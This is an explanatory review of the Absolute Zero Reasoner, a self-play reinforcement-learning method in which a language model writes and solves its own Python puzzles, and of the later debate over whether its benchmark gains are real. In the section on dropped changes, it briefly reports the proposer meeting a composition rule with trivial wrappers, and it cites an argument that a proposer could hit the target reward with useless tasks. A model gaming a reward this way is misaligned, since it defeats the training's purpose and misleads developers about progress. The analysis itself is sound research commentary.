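# Absolute Zero Reasoner: self-play training without human-written tasks, and how its claims have held up

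## May 2025: how one model sets and solves its own tasks

The Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR) is a method for training a language model to reason better without human-written problems. The model invents small programming puzzles, tries to solve them and learns from the results, while a Python interpreter runs the code to determine the correct answers. Andrew Zhao and colleagues at Tsinghua University, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and Pennsylvania State University described it in May 2025 in *Absolute Zero* and presented the paper later that year at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They use "Absolute Zero" for the general idea of a model that makes all of its own training tasks, and AZR is the system they built to test it.

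### The training that AZR builds on

A language model starts out as a base model, a network trained on a very large body of text and code to predict what comes next. It picks up a good deal of mathematics and programming this way, but it solves problems unreliably, so developers train it further. One way is reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward answers more likely.

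In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model trained on people's preferences scores each answer, and that score is the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training openly released language models, replaced the scoring model with a function that checks the answer, and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). If a mathematics problem has a known final answer, a match earns a fixed reward and anything else earns zero, regardless of the reasoning that led to it.

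Developers had usually trained a model to imitate worked solutions before starting reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made skipping that step famous. The DeepSeek team told a base model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another, then trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Researchers call this approach the zero setting because the model sees no example reasoning. AZR reuses DeepSeek's prompt template.

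The zero setting still needs questions and answers. The zero-style models that Zhao and colleagues use for comparison each learned from between 2,000 and 484,000 problems, and the team worries that high-quality problems will run short. They point to pretraining as a warning. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecast that models would be learning from roughly all public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032.

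The parallel is loose, because the forecast concerns the bulk text used in pretraining. RLVR problem sets are tiny by comparison, and the scarce resource there is the skilled labour of writing and checking hard problems. Zhao and colleagues also give a more speculative reason, which is that if AI comes to surpass people, it may have little left to learn from the tasks people can write. They propose letting the model choose its own tasks so as to learn as much as possible from each. They report that a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed, on average, rivals trained on human-collected problems.

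### How far the comparison with AlphaZero goes

Zhao and colleagues place AZR in the tradition of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, as its name suggests. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave AlphaZero only the rules of each game. Its network started with random parameters, so its first moves were random. It learned by playing against itself and scoring each finished game −1, 0 or +1. Within 24 hours it reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. It lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program.

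In both AZR and AlphaZero, one network generates its own training material and something outside the network scores the results. But AlphaZero's network began with nothing and learned all its chess from self-play, while AZR begins with a model already trained on a vast amount of human code and mathematics. If that model scores better after AZR's training, it may have gained a new ability, or the training may have made an old ability easier to bring out. Most of the later argument about AZR is about which of these happened.

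In chess self-play, the opponent is always about as strong as the player, so the difficulty adjusts automatically. Programming puzzles have no opponent, so a model that sets its own could keep writing trivial ones. AZR needs a reward designed to prevent this.

AZR also differs from AlphaZero in breadth. Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each game, and as *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, points out, a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. AZR practises on Python puzzles, yet Zhao and colleagues claim gains in competition mathematics. AlphaZero's record gives no reason to expect such transfer. Pretraining is the obvious candidate explanation, since it covered both programming and mathematics.

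### The training loop

One model plays two roles, using the same parameters but different prompts. As proposer it invents tasks, and as solver it answers them. Each task is built from a triplet of a program, an input, and the program's output for that input, with one of the three hidden from the solver.

Training starts from a single triplet built on the identity function, a program that returns whatever it receives. The base model sees this example and writes new programs and inputs for them. Those that pass the checks below join a seed collection and can serve as examples for later proposals. This continues until the collection reaches four times the batch size, or 256 triplets for a batch of 64 tasks. The model's parameters do not change during this phase. Zhao and colleagues say the base model could have started without any example.

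Each training step then begins with the model proposing tasks. For two of the three task types, deduction and abduction, the proposer sees K = 6 random past triplets and a prompt that asks for something different from them. It writes a program and one input, and Python supplies the output. For the third type, induction, the proposer gets one stored program and writes a set of new inputs for it (ten in the paper's example) and a short message to help the solver.

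Python then tests the proposal, which has to pass three checks:

1. The program runs on its input without an error and returns something. Whatever it returns becomes the output in the triplet.
2. The program uses no banned module. The list covers random numbers, dates and the clock, launching other processes, and parts of the operating-system interface.
3. The program gives the same output when Python runs it a second time.

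The last check is needed because a program whose output varies has no single right answer to compare with. Running the program twice takes little compute but can miss some of these programs. One that returned either of two values at random would pass half the time, although the ban on using random numbers or the clock removes the usual sources of variation.

Valid tasks go into a separate buffer for each task type, whether or not they earned the proposer any reward. AZR draws on these buffers for the six examples and for the programs that induction tasks need. It also uses them to fill a batch when the proposer has produced too few valid tasks, which happens when proposals are badly formatted.

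The solver then answers a batch of tasks of each type, Python checks the answers, and a single step updates the model's parameters using the results from both roles. Zhao and colleagues list 500 such steps in their training settings.

### One program, three tasks

An example from the paper makes the task types concrete. The program sorts a list of n numbers, multiplies the element at position i by (n − i), counting positions from zero, and adds up the results:

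```python
def f(elements):
    n = len(elements)
    s = sorted(elements)
    return sum(s[i] * (n - i) for i in range(n))
```

For the input [1, 2, 3, 4] the sum is 1×4 + 2×3 + 3×2 + 4×1 = 20.

In **deduction**, the solver sees the program and the input [1, 2, 3, 4] and must predict the output, 20. It cannot run the code, so it has to trace the steps in writing. Python then compares the solver's answer with the stored output.

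In **abduction** the solver sees the program and the output 20, and has to find an input that produces it. The original list works. So does [4, 3, 2, 1], because the program sorts first, and so does [20], because a one-element list has its only element multiplied by 1. A checker that compared the solver's input with the original would mark [20] wrong. AZR therefore runs the program on the solver's input and compares the outputs. (The answer [20] also shows that an abduction task can be much easier than it looks. It takes no understanding of the sorting step at all.)

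In **induction**, the program is hidden, and the solver has to write one from the proposer's message and half of the input-output pairs. Here the visible pairs are [1, 2, 3, 4] → 20, [4, 3, 2, 1] → 20, [3, 1, 4, 2] → 20, [1, 2, 2, 3] → 17 and [5] → 5. Python runs the solver's program on every pair, including the half the solver never saw. Without the hidden pairs, a solver could pass with a chain of if-statements that returned the five visible answers.

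The proposer includes a message because infinitely many programs fit any five pairs, so the examples alone don't determine which one it intended. Here the message describes nearly the whole program, which sorts the list, multiplies each element by (n − i) and sums the results. The solver mostly has to translate that description from English into Python.

Zhao and colleagues print the model's answer to this task, and its reasoning goes wrong in the middle. The model uses incorrect multipliers but still arrives at 20. It later "corrects" the outputs for [1, 2, 2, 3] and [5] to 13 and 0, although the outputs it had been given, 17 and 5, were right. It then writes a correct program. The check covers only the program, so the errors in the reasoning go unpenalized. AZR inherits this from RLVR, which generally works the same way.

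### What each role earns

The proposer's reward is the part of AZR that has to stand in for AlphaZero's evenly matched opponent. To estimate how hard a task is, the current model attempts it eight times. If the average success rate is s, the proposer earns

- 0 if s = 0 or s = 1,
- 1 − s otherwise.

Zhao and colleagues call this a learnability reward because the solver learns nothing from tasks it always or never solves. They describe favouring tasks of "moderate difficulty", but the formula gives the highest reward to the hardest task that the solver still solves at least once. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) define a reward, 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, that does peak at a success rate of s = 0.5 and is also zero at both extremes.

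| Successes in 8 attempts | AZR's proposer reward | Reward of Chae and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Chance reduces the difference somewhat. If the solver gets a task right one time in eight on average, all eight attempts will fail about a third of the time, and the proposer will then get no reward. In general, if the solver's true chance of success is p, the proposer's expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)^8. This is about 0.53 for p = 1/8, 0.65 for p = 1/4 and 0.50 for p = 1/2, with the peak near p = 0.26. So AZR's expected reward is highest for tasks that the solver gets right roughly one time in four. Those tasks are hard, but less extreme than you would expect from the table.

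The solver's reward is simpler, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A further rule then overrides these values, giving −0.5 to a response that is wrong but well formatted and −1 to one that breaks the required format.

The two roles conflict to some extent, since the proposer gets little reward for a task that is easy for the solver. Zhao and colleagues found that one role's reward tended to fall when the other's rose. They call the relationship only mildly adversarial, because the proposer gets no reward for a task the solver always fails.

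The format penalties sound like housekeeping, but they can dominate the early part of training. Wingard, in *reproducing absolute zero*, describes a rebuild that three people attempted in about five days, with a 3-billion-parameter model and one narrow family of number-theory puzzles in place of general Python functions. The proposer's reward stayed negative until around step 180 of 200, when the model finally learned to format its proposals, and then rose to about zero. The run ended before the learnability reward had much chance to do anything, so it is hardly a test of AZR. (For scale, Wingard puts the original training of a 7-billion-parameter model at about 60 hours on four A800 graphics processors.)

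### Six baselines for one update

Reinforcement learning methods of this kind subtract a baseline, an estimate of the typical reward, from these rewards before updating the model. This is because a reward of 0.5 is high if similar responses usually earn 0.1 but low if they usually earn 0.9. The method behind *DeepSeek-R1* samples 16 answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. An alternative, REINFORCE++, uses one average for the whole batch.

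AZR takes a middle course, which Zhao and colleagues call Task-Relative REINFORCE++. Three task types and two roles make six combinations, and each combination keeps its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. A response with reward r then counts as

A = (r − μ) / σ,

and the update makes responses with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. The separation matters because the combinations pay on different scales. A proposer can never earn more than 0.875, while a correct answer always earns the solver 1. With one shared average, an excellent proposal could look mediocre next to a routine correct deduction. With six, the update compares proposals for deduction tasks only with other proposals for deduction tasks.

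All six streams still update the same parameters, so training the model to propose tasks can help or hurt its ability to solve them. Zhao and colleagues also leave out a common safeguard, a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model, whereas *DeepSeek-R1* includes a small penalty of this kind.

### What "zero data" leaves in

The May 2025 version of *Absolute Zero* claimed that AZR improves without relying on "any external data". The NeurIPS abstract narrows this to "any external human or distillation data" (distillation means training on another model's outputs), but later still describes AZR as "trained entirely without external data". The narrower phrase is more accurate, though it holds only for the reinforcement-learning stage. Chae and colleagues describe AZR as, in effect, RLVR on whatever tasks the proposer produces. AZR does away with the collected set of questions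 and answers.

AZR still depends on human design. Zhao and colleagues wrote the prompts, which describe to the proposer in some detail what a good puzzle looks like. They also chose the three task types, the list of banned modules, the test for repeatable output, and the sizes of the rewards and penalties. The Python interpreter checks every answer, which limits AZR to questions that running a program can settle.

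The largest human contribution by far is the pretrained model. The experiments use Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model from Meta. Before AZR training begins, these models have already learned how to write working Python programs from text and code that mostly came from people. Silver and colleagues could train AlphaZero from random parameters because even a random chess player makes legal moves, and every game it finishes has a result to learn from. If AZR started from random parameters, the model would answer the first prompt with gibberish that would not run as Python. The seed collection would never grow past the identity function, and the solver would have nothing to practise on.

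## The reported gains, and which parts of the method produced them

AZR practises only on puzzles it makes itself, so Zhao and colleagues tested it on nine benchmarks of problems written by people. The three coding benchmarks are HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which ask for short Python functions, and the harder LiveCodeBench. The six mathematics benchmarks are the 2024 and 2025 AIME papers, AMC'23 (another American competition), MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench. Zhao and colleagues call all nine out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training tasks. That seems right for mathematics, but the coding tests are closer to AZR's induction task, which also asks for a Python function.

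Every model answered by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next piece of text, so a repeat run should give the same answer. The overall score is the average of the coding average and the mathematics average. Because there are three coding tests and six mathematics tests, each coding test counts twice as much as each mathematics test.

The competing models all start from a 7-billion-parameter (7B) version of Qwen2.5. The versions are the base model, a Coder model with extra training on code, a Math model, and an Instruct model that Alibaba tuned to follow instructions. The competing models were then trained with reinforcement learning on curated problem sets.

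### Results at 7 billion parameters

These are the scores, in per cent, for the two AZR models and a selection of the others in *Absolute Zero*:

| Model | Starting model | Curated problems | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | – | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | – | – | 56.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |
| AceCoder-Rule | Coder | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
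| CodeR1-12k | Instruct | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Base | 8,500 | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Base | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Oat-Zero | Math | 8,500 | 45.5 | 44.3 | 44.9 |
| PRIME-Zero | Coder or Math (the paper gives both) | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |
| **AZR-Base-7B** | Base | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| **AZR-Coder-7B** | Coder | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

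AZR-Coder-7B gained 10.2 points overall and AZR-Base-7B gained 7.0. Both models improved far more in mathematics than in coding, even though they trained only on Python puzzles.

The NeurIPS abstract of *Absolute Zero* claims "overall SOTA performance" (state of the art). In May 2025 that meant AZR-Coder-7B scored 1.8 points higher overall than Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best rival, and its coding average was 0.3 points above that of CodeR1-12k. In mathematics it was behind PRIME-Zero, Oat-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. The overall score also gives coding tests double weight. In a plain average over the nine benchmarks, the lead over Open-Reasoner-Zero shrinks to 0.3 points (46.6 to 46.3).

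The comparison left out models that learned by imitating a stronger one. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested a 7B model that DeepSeek had trained on worked solutions. That model scored 52.3% on the 2024 AIME and 94.1% on MATH-500, while AZR-Coder-7B scored 20.0% and 72.6%. AZR was designed to learn without a stronger model as a teacher, so the gap doesn't count against it as an experiment, but AZR was not the best 7B mathematics model available in May 2025.

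Comparing models that share a starting point is a fairer test of the method. Starting from the Coder model, AZR beat AceCoder-Rule by 1.6 points in coding and 10.6 in mathematics. Starting from the plain base model, AZR scored 46.8 after training on puzzles it made itself. SimpleRL-Zoo scored 46.3 with 8,500 curated mathematics problems, and Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 48.6 with 57,000. That is a good result for a method with no problem set, though more modest than the abstract suggests.

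Zhao and colleagues emphasize the transfer from code to mathematics. Their two AZR models gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics, while the six rivals that trained on code gained 0.65 on average. That comparison isn't quite fair, because four of the six started from Instruct models, which already scored about 37 and had less room to improve. The two AceCoder models that started from Coder gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. AZR's gain of 15.2 from the same start is still much larger, which supports the transfer claim, but the gap is smaller than the comparison with the six-model average shows.

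AZR-Base-7B beats Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 0.1 points. According to *Absolute Zero*, Alibaba tuned the Instruct model on about a million worked examples, then used reinforcement learning on 150,000 question-answer pairs. The benchmark scores are consistent with two interpretations of this near-tie. It could be a success for AZR, which matched the Instruct model without any of that data, or it could hint that AZR brings out of the base model roughly what ordinary tuning does.

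### How far a few questions can move the scores

Each AIME exam has 30 questions, so one correct answer adds 3.3 points to the score. AMC'23 has 40, so each is worth 2.5 points. AZR-Coder-7B scored 20.0% on the 2024 AIME, up from 6.7% for its starting model, which means it solved six questions instead of two. Over both years, it solved nine of 60, the same as Open-Reasoner-Zero, while PRIME-Zero and Oat-Zero solved 14 each.

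Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how unstable such scores are by running nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. Scores on the 2024 AIME varied by up to 15 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of a different training method, calls a three-point AIME gain from a single run "usually noise". Greedy decoding doesn't fix this, because it makes a run repeatable but still gives only one run, and a slightly earlier or later version of the same model might get several different questions right.

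The larger tests are steadier. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) gives their sizes as 500 problems for MATH-500, 272 for Minerva and 675 for OlympiadBench. Converted into problems solved, AZR-Coder-7B went

- from 270 to 363 on MATH-500,
- from 47 to 99 on Minerva,
- from 148 to 258 on OlympiadBench.

Luck in decoding does not produce gains like these. AZR training clearly raised the scores of its starting model, whatever the reason.

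The 1.8-point lead over Open-Reasoner-Zero is much less certain. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested that model over several seeds, and their six mathematics scores average 43.0, compared with the 41.6 that Zhao and colleagues reported. Using the retested figure cuts AZR's overall lead to about 1.1 points. Hochlehnert's paper came out a month before AZR's, so it doesn't retest AZR, whose own average could rise or fall if retested. The coding lead is only 0.3 points, and a change of two problems on the 164-problem HumanEval+ would be enough to erase it.

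### Larger models, and Llama

Zhao and colleagues also trained smaller and larger Qwen2.5 models and one Llama model. The averages for the 14B base model below come from its individual benchmark scores, and the gains are differences between the scores. (One table in the paper prints 10.5 and 13.5 for the 7B and 14B Coder models, but its text has 10.2 and 13.2, which match the scores.)

| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall | Gain |
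|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.5 → 58.2 | 28.7 → 41.9 | 42.1 → 50.1 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 | 3.2 |

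"Absolute Zero" concludes from its three Coder models that bigger models gain more. It also reports that on tests resembling AZR's own puzzles, the 7B and 14B models kept improving after 200 training steps, while the 3B model levelled off.

The overall gains of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points make the trend look stronger than it is. It appears only in mathematics, since the coding gains are 3.7, 5.0 and 3.6. The 14B Coder model also has a suspiciously low starting score in mathematics. It solved no AIME question in either year and got 10.7% on Minerva, where the 3B model got 18.4%. The larger model is unlikely to know less mathematics. More likely, the test failed to measure what it knew, perhaps because it gave its answers in the wrong form. If so, part of its 22.8-point gain in mathematics is ability it already had.

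The plain base models don't have this problem, and their gain grows only from 7.0 to 8.0 points when the model doubles in size. So AZR still works at 14 billion parameters, but there is little reason to expect the gains to keep growing in larger models.

A related claim is that skill at coding helps AZR improve reasoning in general. The 7B Coder model began 3.6 points behind the plain base model in mathematics and finished 0.7 ahead. At 14B, the Coder model also finished ahead, by 1.1. But one more correct AIME answer adds nearly 0.6 points to these averages, so I wouldn't rely on leads of only one or two questions.

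AZR's results are weakest on Llama-3.1-8B. It raised the model's score from 16.0 to 19.2, while SimpleRL-Zoo, which trains on curated mathematics problems, raised it to 20.5. The gap is wider on MATH-500, where AZR scored 13.2% and SimpleRL-Zoo scored 22.2%. Most of AZR's coding gain on Llama comes from LiveCodeBench, where the untrained model scored zero. Zhao and colleagues attribute the small improvement to a weaker starting model.

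Some scores also fell. The 14B base model dropped from 78.0% to 70.7% on HumanEval+, solving 12 fewer problems, while its LiveCodeBench score rose from 21.7% to 35.2%. The 7B base model lost 1.9 points on HumanEval+, and Llama lost 2.9 points on MBPP+. Practising on self-made Python puzzles can evidently make a model worse at some ordinary Python tasks, which an average over three tests does not show.

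### Taking the method apart

Zhao and colleagues tested which parts of AZR matter by removing them one at a time and retraining, a procedure called ablation. They had limited computing resources, so they did this only with the 7B base model.

| Version | Coding | Mathematics | Overall | Gain over base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction tasks only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 | 3.5 |
| No induction tasks | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 | 4.0 |
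| No past examples for the proposer | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 | 4.0 |
| Proposer left untrained | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 | 5.6 |
| Full method | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 | 7.0 |

Half of the gain remains when the model trains only on predicting the outputs of programs. Adding the other two task types produces the rest, nearly all of it in mathematics.

The most informative comparison leaves the proposer untrained. The model still invents tasks but gets no reward for inventing good ones, and only the solver's results update the parameters. This version still gains 5.6 points, so training the proposer accounts for 1.4 of the full method's 7.0 points, or a fifth. That is a small share for the learnability reward, which was meant to take the place of AlphaZero's evenly matched opponent. Zhao and colleagues concede that proposer training "may not be the most critical factor for now" and suggest that learning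 two roles at once may cause some interference. The paper reports only one run per version, so even the 1.4-point difference is uncertain.

Chae and colleagues found something similar when they reran AZR's code with their own proposer reward, which peaks when the solver succeeds half the time. Final validation accuracy fell by 2%, so changing the reward made little difference. They nevertheless conclude that the proposer is "the critical component for improvement", because its puzzles get harder as training goes on. But a proposer could be critical without its training mattering much. Chae and colleagues did run a version with an untrained proposer, but they report only how varied its output stayed, with no accuracy score to compare with the 1.4 points.

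Other self-play systems do seem to need a trained proposer. In *Search Self-play* (2025), which trains agents to answer questions by searching, training both roles clearly beat training the solver alone. With a fixed proposer, the solver soon mastered the proposed tasks and its reward levelled off near 0.9. AZR's untrained proposer still changes whenever the solver learns, because the two roles share their parameters. That may be why AZR loses so little without proposer training.

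There is also a theoretical reason to distrust rewards based on success rates. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that a capable enough proposer can reach the success rate that gets the highest reward with tasks that teach the solver nothing useful, and names Absolute Zero as open to a "tunnel-vision" version of this. For instance, a proposer could keep the difficulty at the right level by setting only multiplications of ever longer numbers, and the solver would learn nothing but long multiplication.

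AZR's prompt shows the proposer past examples and tells it to write something different from them. Removing these examples lowered performance by 3.0 points, about twice the drop from leaving the proposer untrained. Zhao and colleagues think the examples help by making the tasks more varied. If so, this part of the prompt helped AZR more than the reward designed for that purpose.

The ablations do not include a run on a fixed set of puzzles written once by the base model. Without that run, we cannot tell how much of the remaining 5.6 points depends on self-play and how much would come from training on any large set of checkable Python exercises.

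### Changes that did not help

Zhao and colleagues also report a number of ideas that they tried and dropped. Several were attempts to give the proposer better material or better incentives:

- **Human-written seeds.** They filled the starting collection with programs from LeetCode, a site of coding exercises. Coding scores were higher at first but levelled off at about the same place, and mathematics ended up lower than with the model's own seeds.
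- **Rewards for complexity or diversity.** They paid the proposer extra for complicated programs, or for programs unlike the examples it had seen. Neither made a significant difference. In the ordinary version, both complexity and diversity rose during training anyway.
- **Composed functions.** They made the proposer build new programs out of one to three old ones, so that difficulty would accumulate. The model often wrote a program that just called the old one, f(g(x)) = g(x), which met the requirement and added no difficulty.
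- **A fourth task type.** The solver had to predict which error a faulty program would raise. This used more computing and brought no noticeable change.

The LeetCode result is the most favourable to the idea of Absolute Zero, because human-written programs gave no lasting advantage. The composed functions are a small but real example of a proposer that technically follows a rule while producing tasks from which the model learns nothing.

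Two other experiments tried to make the puzzles harder by cleaning them up. In one, the team deleted the comments that proposers often wrote to explain their code before showing the puzzles to the solver. Performance dropped significantly. The team thinks the comments act as hints, and that some puzzles are impossible without them.

Zhao and colleagues also noticed that some programs contained global variables (values defined outside the main function) that revealed the answer, especially when the solver had to find an input. Removing these variables lowered performance on the self-play tasks. They suggest that the proposer could not learn properly when its programs were altered after it wrote them, though the drop would also be expected if the solver had been reading off some of the answers. They also argue that a solver may still learn from reasoning its way to an answer it can already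 see. They left the variables in, so AZR trains on some puzzles that include the answer.

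## Mid-2025 to 2026: do the gains come from self-play or from the base model?

If AZR mainly brought out ability that the Qwen2.5 models already had from pretraining, almost any reinforcement learning might have raised their scores. A month after AZR appeared, an experiment with a different kind of training made this possibility hard to dismiss.

### Rewards from a coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on ordinary mathematics problems but decided each reward by a coin toss, regardless of whether the answer was correct. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points. It rose by 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers, and by 24.1 when they rewarded only answers that matched a chosen wrong answer.

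Random rewards mostly failed to improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. They also had little effect on the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than any of the models' training data. On that test, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

Random rewards can improve Qwen2.5-Math partly because the model already often wrote Python while working on mathematics problems, even though nothing ran the code. Shao and colleagues found that its answers on MATH-500 were right 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 28.0% when they didn't. After training with uninformative rewards, the share of answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90%.

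According to Shao and colleagues, the rest of the answer is a side effect of the training algorithm. To keep training stable, the algorithm limits how far it moves the probability of each token (a word or part of a word). If a token's probability rises above 1.2 times its old value, the algorithm ignores rewards that would push it higher but still applies those that push it down. Below 0.8 times the old value, it does the reverse. With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average between these limits, while outside them only pushes back toward the old value still apply.

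A token that starts with a probability of 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6, and both can take effect. A token that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit ever takes effect and the token tends to become more likely. Random rewards therefore reinforce whatever the model was already very likely to write.

AZR might benefit from the same habit. Because it trains only on Python, it could make a model write more code when answering mathematics questions, which would help explain the transfer from code to mathematics. This is a conjecture, but counting how many answers contain code before and after AZR training would be an easy way to test it.

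### Test problems the models had seen before

In *Reasoning or Memorization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed a simpler explanation for the coin-toss result: the test problems were in Qwen2.5's pretraining data. They gave models the beginning of a problem and checked whether the models could complete it word for word. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question, which asks about 2^24 being a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B produced a different question.

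These are the percentages of problems that each model completed exactly after seeing the first 60%:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AZR-Base-7B starts from Qwen2.5-7B, which had evidently memorized a fair number of these problems, though fewer than the Math model. The study did not cover the Coder models, but they belong to the same family, so some of AZR's gains on MATH-500, AMC and the 2024 AIME could come from better recall. Recall is a poor explanation for the gain on Minerva, where AZR training more than doubled the Coder model's correct answers, because neither Qwen model in the study could complete more than a tiny fraction of those problems. Learning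 to give answers in the expected form could still account for part of that gain.

To test coin-toss rewards on problems that no model could have seen, the team wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions. The resulting dataset, RandomCalculation, has 1,000 problems at each length from 1 to 20 steps. The answers often have many decimal places, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost never pay. The team gave partial credit instead. For an answer a and a correct value b, the reward was

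r = 1 − 0.5·min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5·min(|a − b| / |b|, 1),

with a tiny constant added to |b| to avoid division by zero. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and held back 300, once with 5-step and once with 10-step problems. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, beyond the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards produced unstable training with little or no gain, and inverted rewards ruined performance.

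Wu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that memorized problems explain the gains from random rewards. That seems premature, because long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in more ways than being new to the model. For instance, writing Python without running it helps little with a ten-step calculation to several decimal places. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026) argues that random rewards can also help on uncontaminated problems.

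*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 model on prompts that told it to solve a mathematics problem but contained random tokens in place of the problem. Coin tosses again decided the rewards. The model's accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, but only when the prompts kept the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, so large gains from random rewards are not limited to Qwen. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, treats the cause as an open question.

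### Starting scores, and a missing control

The size of a reported gain also depends on the baseline score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported lower scores for the untrained models than Alibaba or independent testers had measured. In several cases the trained model did worse than a properly tested untrained one. Better prompts, sampling settings and ways of extracting answers would have produced the same improvement without training.

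*Spurious Rewards*, for example, reports a starting score of 49.4% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured about 64%. From that higher starting point, the gain from coin-toss rewards would be around 6 or 7 points instead of 21.4. A better testing procedure might also have raised the score after training, so a fair correction would require retesting the model both before and after training. *Absolute Zero* avoids this error, giving the same model 64.8%, but its starting mathematics score for the 14B Coder model looks far too low.

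None of these studies tested AZR. The obvious control would keep AZR's prompts, puzzles and Python checks on proposals, but reward the solver at random. If mathematics scores still rose by 10 or 15 points, the correctness of the solver's answers would have contributed little to the gains. If scores did not rise, the coin-toss objection would be much weaker against AZR. Neither the ablations in *Absolute Zero* nor the later experiments of Chae and colleagues include this control, although the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends controls of this kind for reinforcement learning research in general.

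AZR's small gain on Llama fits either account. AZR may need a stronger starting model, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, or Llama may have had less hidden ability to bring out.

### Giving the base model hundreds of attempts

Another way to test whether training adds new abilities is to give the base model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the single-attempt rate to 60%, the benchmark score jumps even though the model could already solve the problem.

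Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison for several models trained by RLVR, including SimpleRL-Zoo and Oat-Zero. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the untrained ones overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, an untrained 32B model led by about 9 points at k = 128. The team also read the reasoning behind rare successes to rule out lucky guesses. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the untrained model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest questions it answered.

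Andrew Zhao, the lead author of *Absolute Zero*, also co-authored this paper, which came out a month earlier. So he helped raise this doubt about RLVR before publishing a new form of the method.

Chae and colleagues ran the test on AZR in October 2025, using its published code with the 3B and 7B Qwen2.5-Coder models. On HumanEval+, MBPP+ and AIME problems, the AZR models did better at small k and their starting models did better at large k, though the large-k difference was not statistically significant. So AZR may not have reduced the models' abilities, but there is no sign that it helped them find solutions they couldn't already find.

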